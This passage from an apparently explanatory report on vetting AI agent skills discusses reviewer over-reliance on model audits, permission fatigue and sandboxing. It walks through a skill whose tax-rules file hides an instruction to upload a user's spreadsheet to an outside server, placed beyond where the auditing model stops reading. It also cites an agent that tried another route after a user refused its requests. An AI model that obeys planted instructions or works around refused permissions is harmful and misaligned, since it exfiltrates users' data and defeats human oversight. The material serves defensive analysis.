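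They also cite an experiment that suggests a person adds much less after reading the model's review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in small programs and asked 29 professional developers to review them. The developers completed 72 reviews, a third of them working alone, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (which then used GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that named every planted problem and that the researchers presented as automatic.

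Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also found 50%, although that review had already identified 42% on average. If they had searched as well as the developers working alone and added their findings to ChatGPT's list, they should have reached roughly 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). Instead they kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

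The developers could find problems that ChatGPT had missed, but its review drew their attention elsewhere, which is a different problem from two models sharing blind spots. The review did not save them time either. They took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes for those working alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the developers who received a complete list of the planted problems took about as long, because they had to check each comment against the code.

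The experiment is limited because it used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, included only 24 reviews per condition, and mostly planted quality problems, such as duplicated code. A developer who knows that a skill may be malicious might search harder. But the effect could also be worse for skills, because a clean audit flags no lines and gives the reader no reason to start looking.

### Whether to judge before seeing the verdict

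Tufano and colleagues recommend using automated reviews as an extra check after a person has read the code. Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred to see the model's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference shows what they find convenient, but it doesn't measure which problems they miss.

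In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, participants explained in writing why they preferred one security fix before they learned who had supposedly written it. Some then switched, but most ignored this information. A written first judgement may therefore be fairly robust, though the researchers did not test a group that saw the authorship labels first.

Someone reviewing a single skill can easily follow this order. A hub can't, because it uses the audit to decide which skills people should read. It could still withhold the findings until reviewers have read the skill and written a first opinion. If it also mixed in some skills the audit had passed, reviewers could not assume everything in the queue was suspicious, and the hub would learn how many attacks its audit was missing.

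### Approving what an agent does

Human review continues after installation when an agent asks permission to run a command or contact a server. This is much weaker than reading a skill beforehand, and most of Anthropic's testers failed to reject a clearly dangerous command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

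More detail in the prompt would help only up to a point. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, saving a file to a shared folder is harmless unless another skill publishes that folder. Refusing a request may also not be enough to keep the agent within the intended limit. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then tried a different approach. The person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

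Asking users for approval less often can reduce fatigue, but the protection that remains depends on which actions still require approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with every prompt. When the agent asked only about amounts of money and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. In 25% of all sessions, they succeeded through actions that the agent no longer asked about. The exact numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire.

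Isolation can spare the user most of these decisions. If a sandbox blocks the network and most of the disk, the agent can run ordinary commands inside it without asking and request permission only when it needs to go outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Otherwise, the agent will take harmful actions without asking. As an alternative, commercial agents usually offer a model that reviews each action, and according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), users may have little or no control over how it decides.

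### One skill from download to update

Suppose a self-employed accountant finds a skill called receipt-filer, which reads scanned receipts and enters the totals in a spreadsheet. The folder contains SKILL.md, a short script and a very long file of tax rules. The tax file also contains an instruction for the agent to upload the finished spreadsheet to receipt-backup.example "for compliance", but that instruction comes after the point where the model auditing the skill stops reading.

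She first checks the source. The author's account is two months old and has no other projects, which proves nothing. The check would have been more useful if receipt-filer had been a copy of a well-known skill under a similar name. She then downloads one fixed version to a folder her agent doesn't load skills from and records its file hashes.

Next she starts the audit, using a model that can read the folder but can't run commands or use the web. While it runs, she reads SKILL.md and writes down that the skill should need the receipts folder and permission to write one spreadsheet, but no keys or internet access. The audit returns no findings but lists the tax rules as only partly read.

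She uses her notes and that list to decide where to look. A skill that doesn't need the internet shouldn't contain instructions to send anything, so she searches the rest of the tax rules for web addresses and sentences addressed to the agent. If she does this carefully, she finds the upload instruction and deletes the skill. She should also search the part the model did read, because a model can open the right file and still miss the problem. In tests by Yang, He and colleagues, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but reported the bug in only 56.2%.

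If she is in a hurry and skips this step, the isolated trial can still expose the instruction. She runs the whole agent in a container with a few invented receipts, no real keys and no network access except the connection to the agent's model. When the agent follows the instruction, the upload fails and the attempt appears in the log. The trial would show nothing if the agent opened the tax rules only for foreign receipts and she hadn't included one. She therefore keeps the same restrictions for her real work, so that they would block the upload whenever the agent tried it. They cause her little inconvenience because this skill has no legitimate use for the internet.

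If receipt-filer had been harmless and she had kept it, she would not have updated it until she had compared the new version with the approved one, audited the whole folder again and repeated the trial.

The costs below are rough estimates, except for the audit, whose cost comes from the measurements by Yang and colleagues.

| Step | What it catches best | Cost | How a clean audit can weaken it |
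|---|---|---|---|
| Check the source | Copies and lookalike names | A few minutes | She may skip it if the audit comes first |
| Audit | Known attacks and visible theft | Under $1 and a few minutes | An earlier clean result may make a new audit seem unnecessary |
| Read the files | Attacks in unread parts, and facts outside the folder | Up to an hour | She looks less carefully, or only at flagged lines |
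| Run in isolation | Theft through files or network access the skill doesn't need | An hour or more to set up, then some inconvenience | She allows more access because the skill "passed" |
| Audit updates | Later changes to the skill | The audit and some reading each time | She trusts the name and installs new versions automatically |

She can avoid the worst of these effects by deciding what access to allow before she reads the audit report. She then bases the settings on what the skill needs, and a clean result gives her no reason to loosen them.

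Combining an audit, isolation and human review isn't worthwhile for every skill. With the invented figures from the start of this section, an audit costs a dollar or less and reduces the expected loss by almost $15, and isolation pays for itself once someone has used the same settings for enough skills. After both, the remaining expected loss is only about 24 cents, too little to justify an hour of human review. That hour makes more sense for a company that will give the skill to 500 employees, where the same calculation gives a remaining expected loss of about $120, or for an accountant whose clients' records are worth far more than $10,000.
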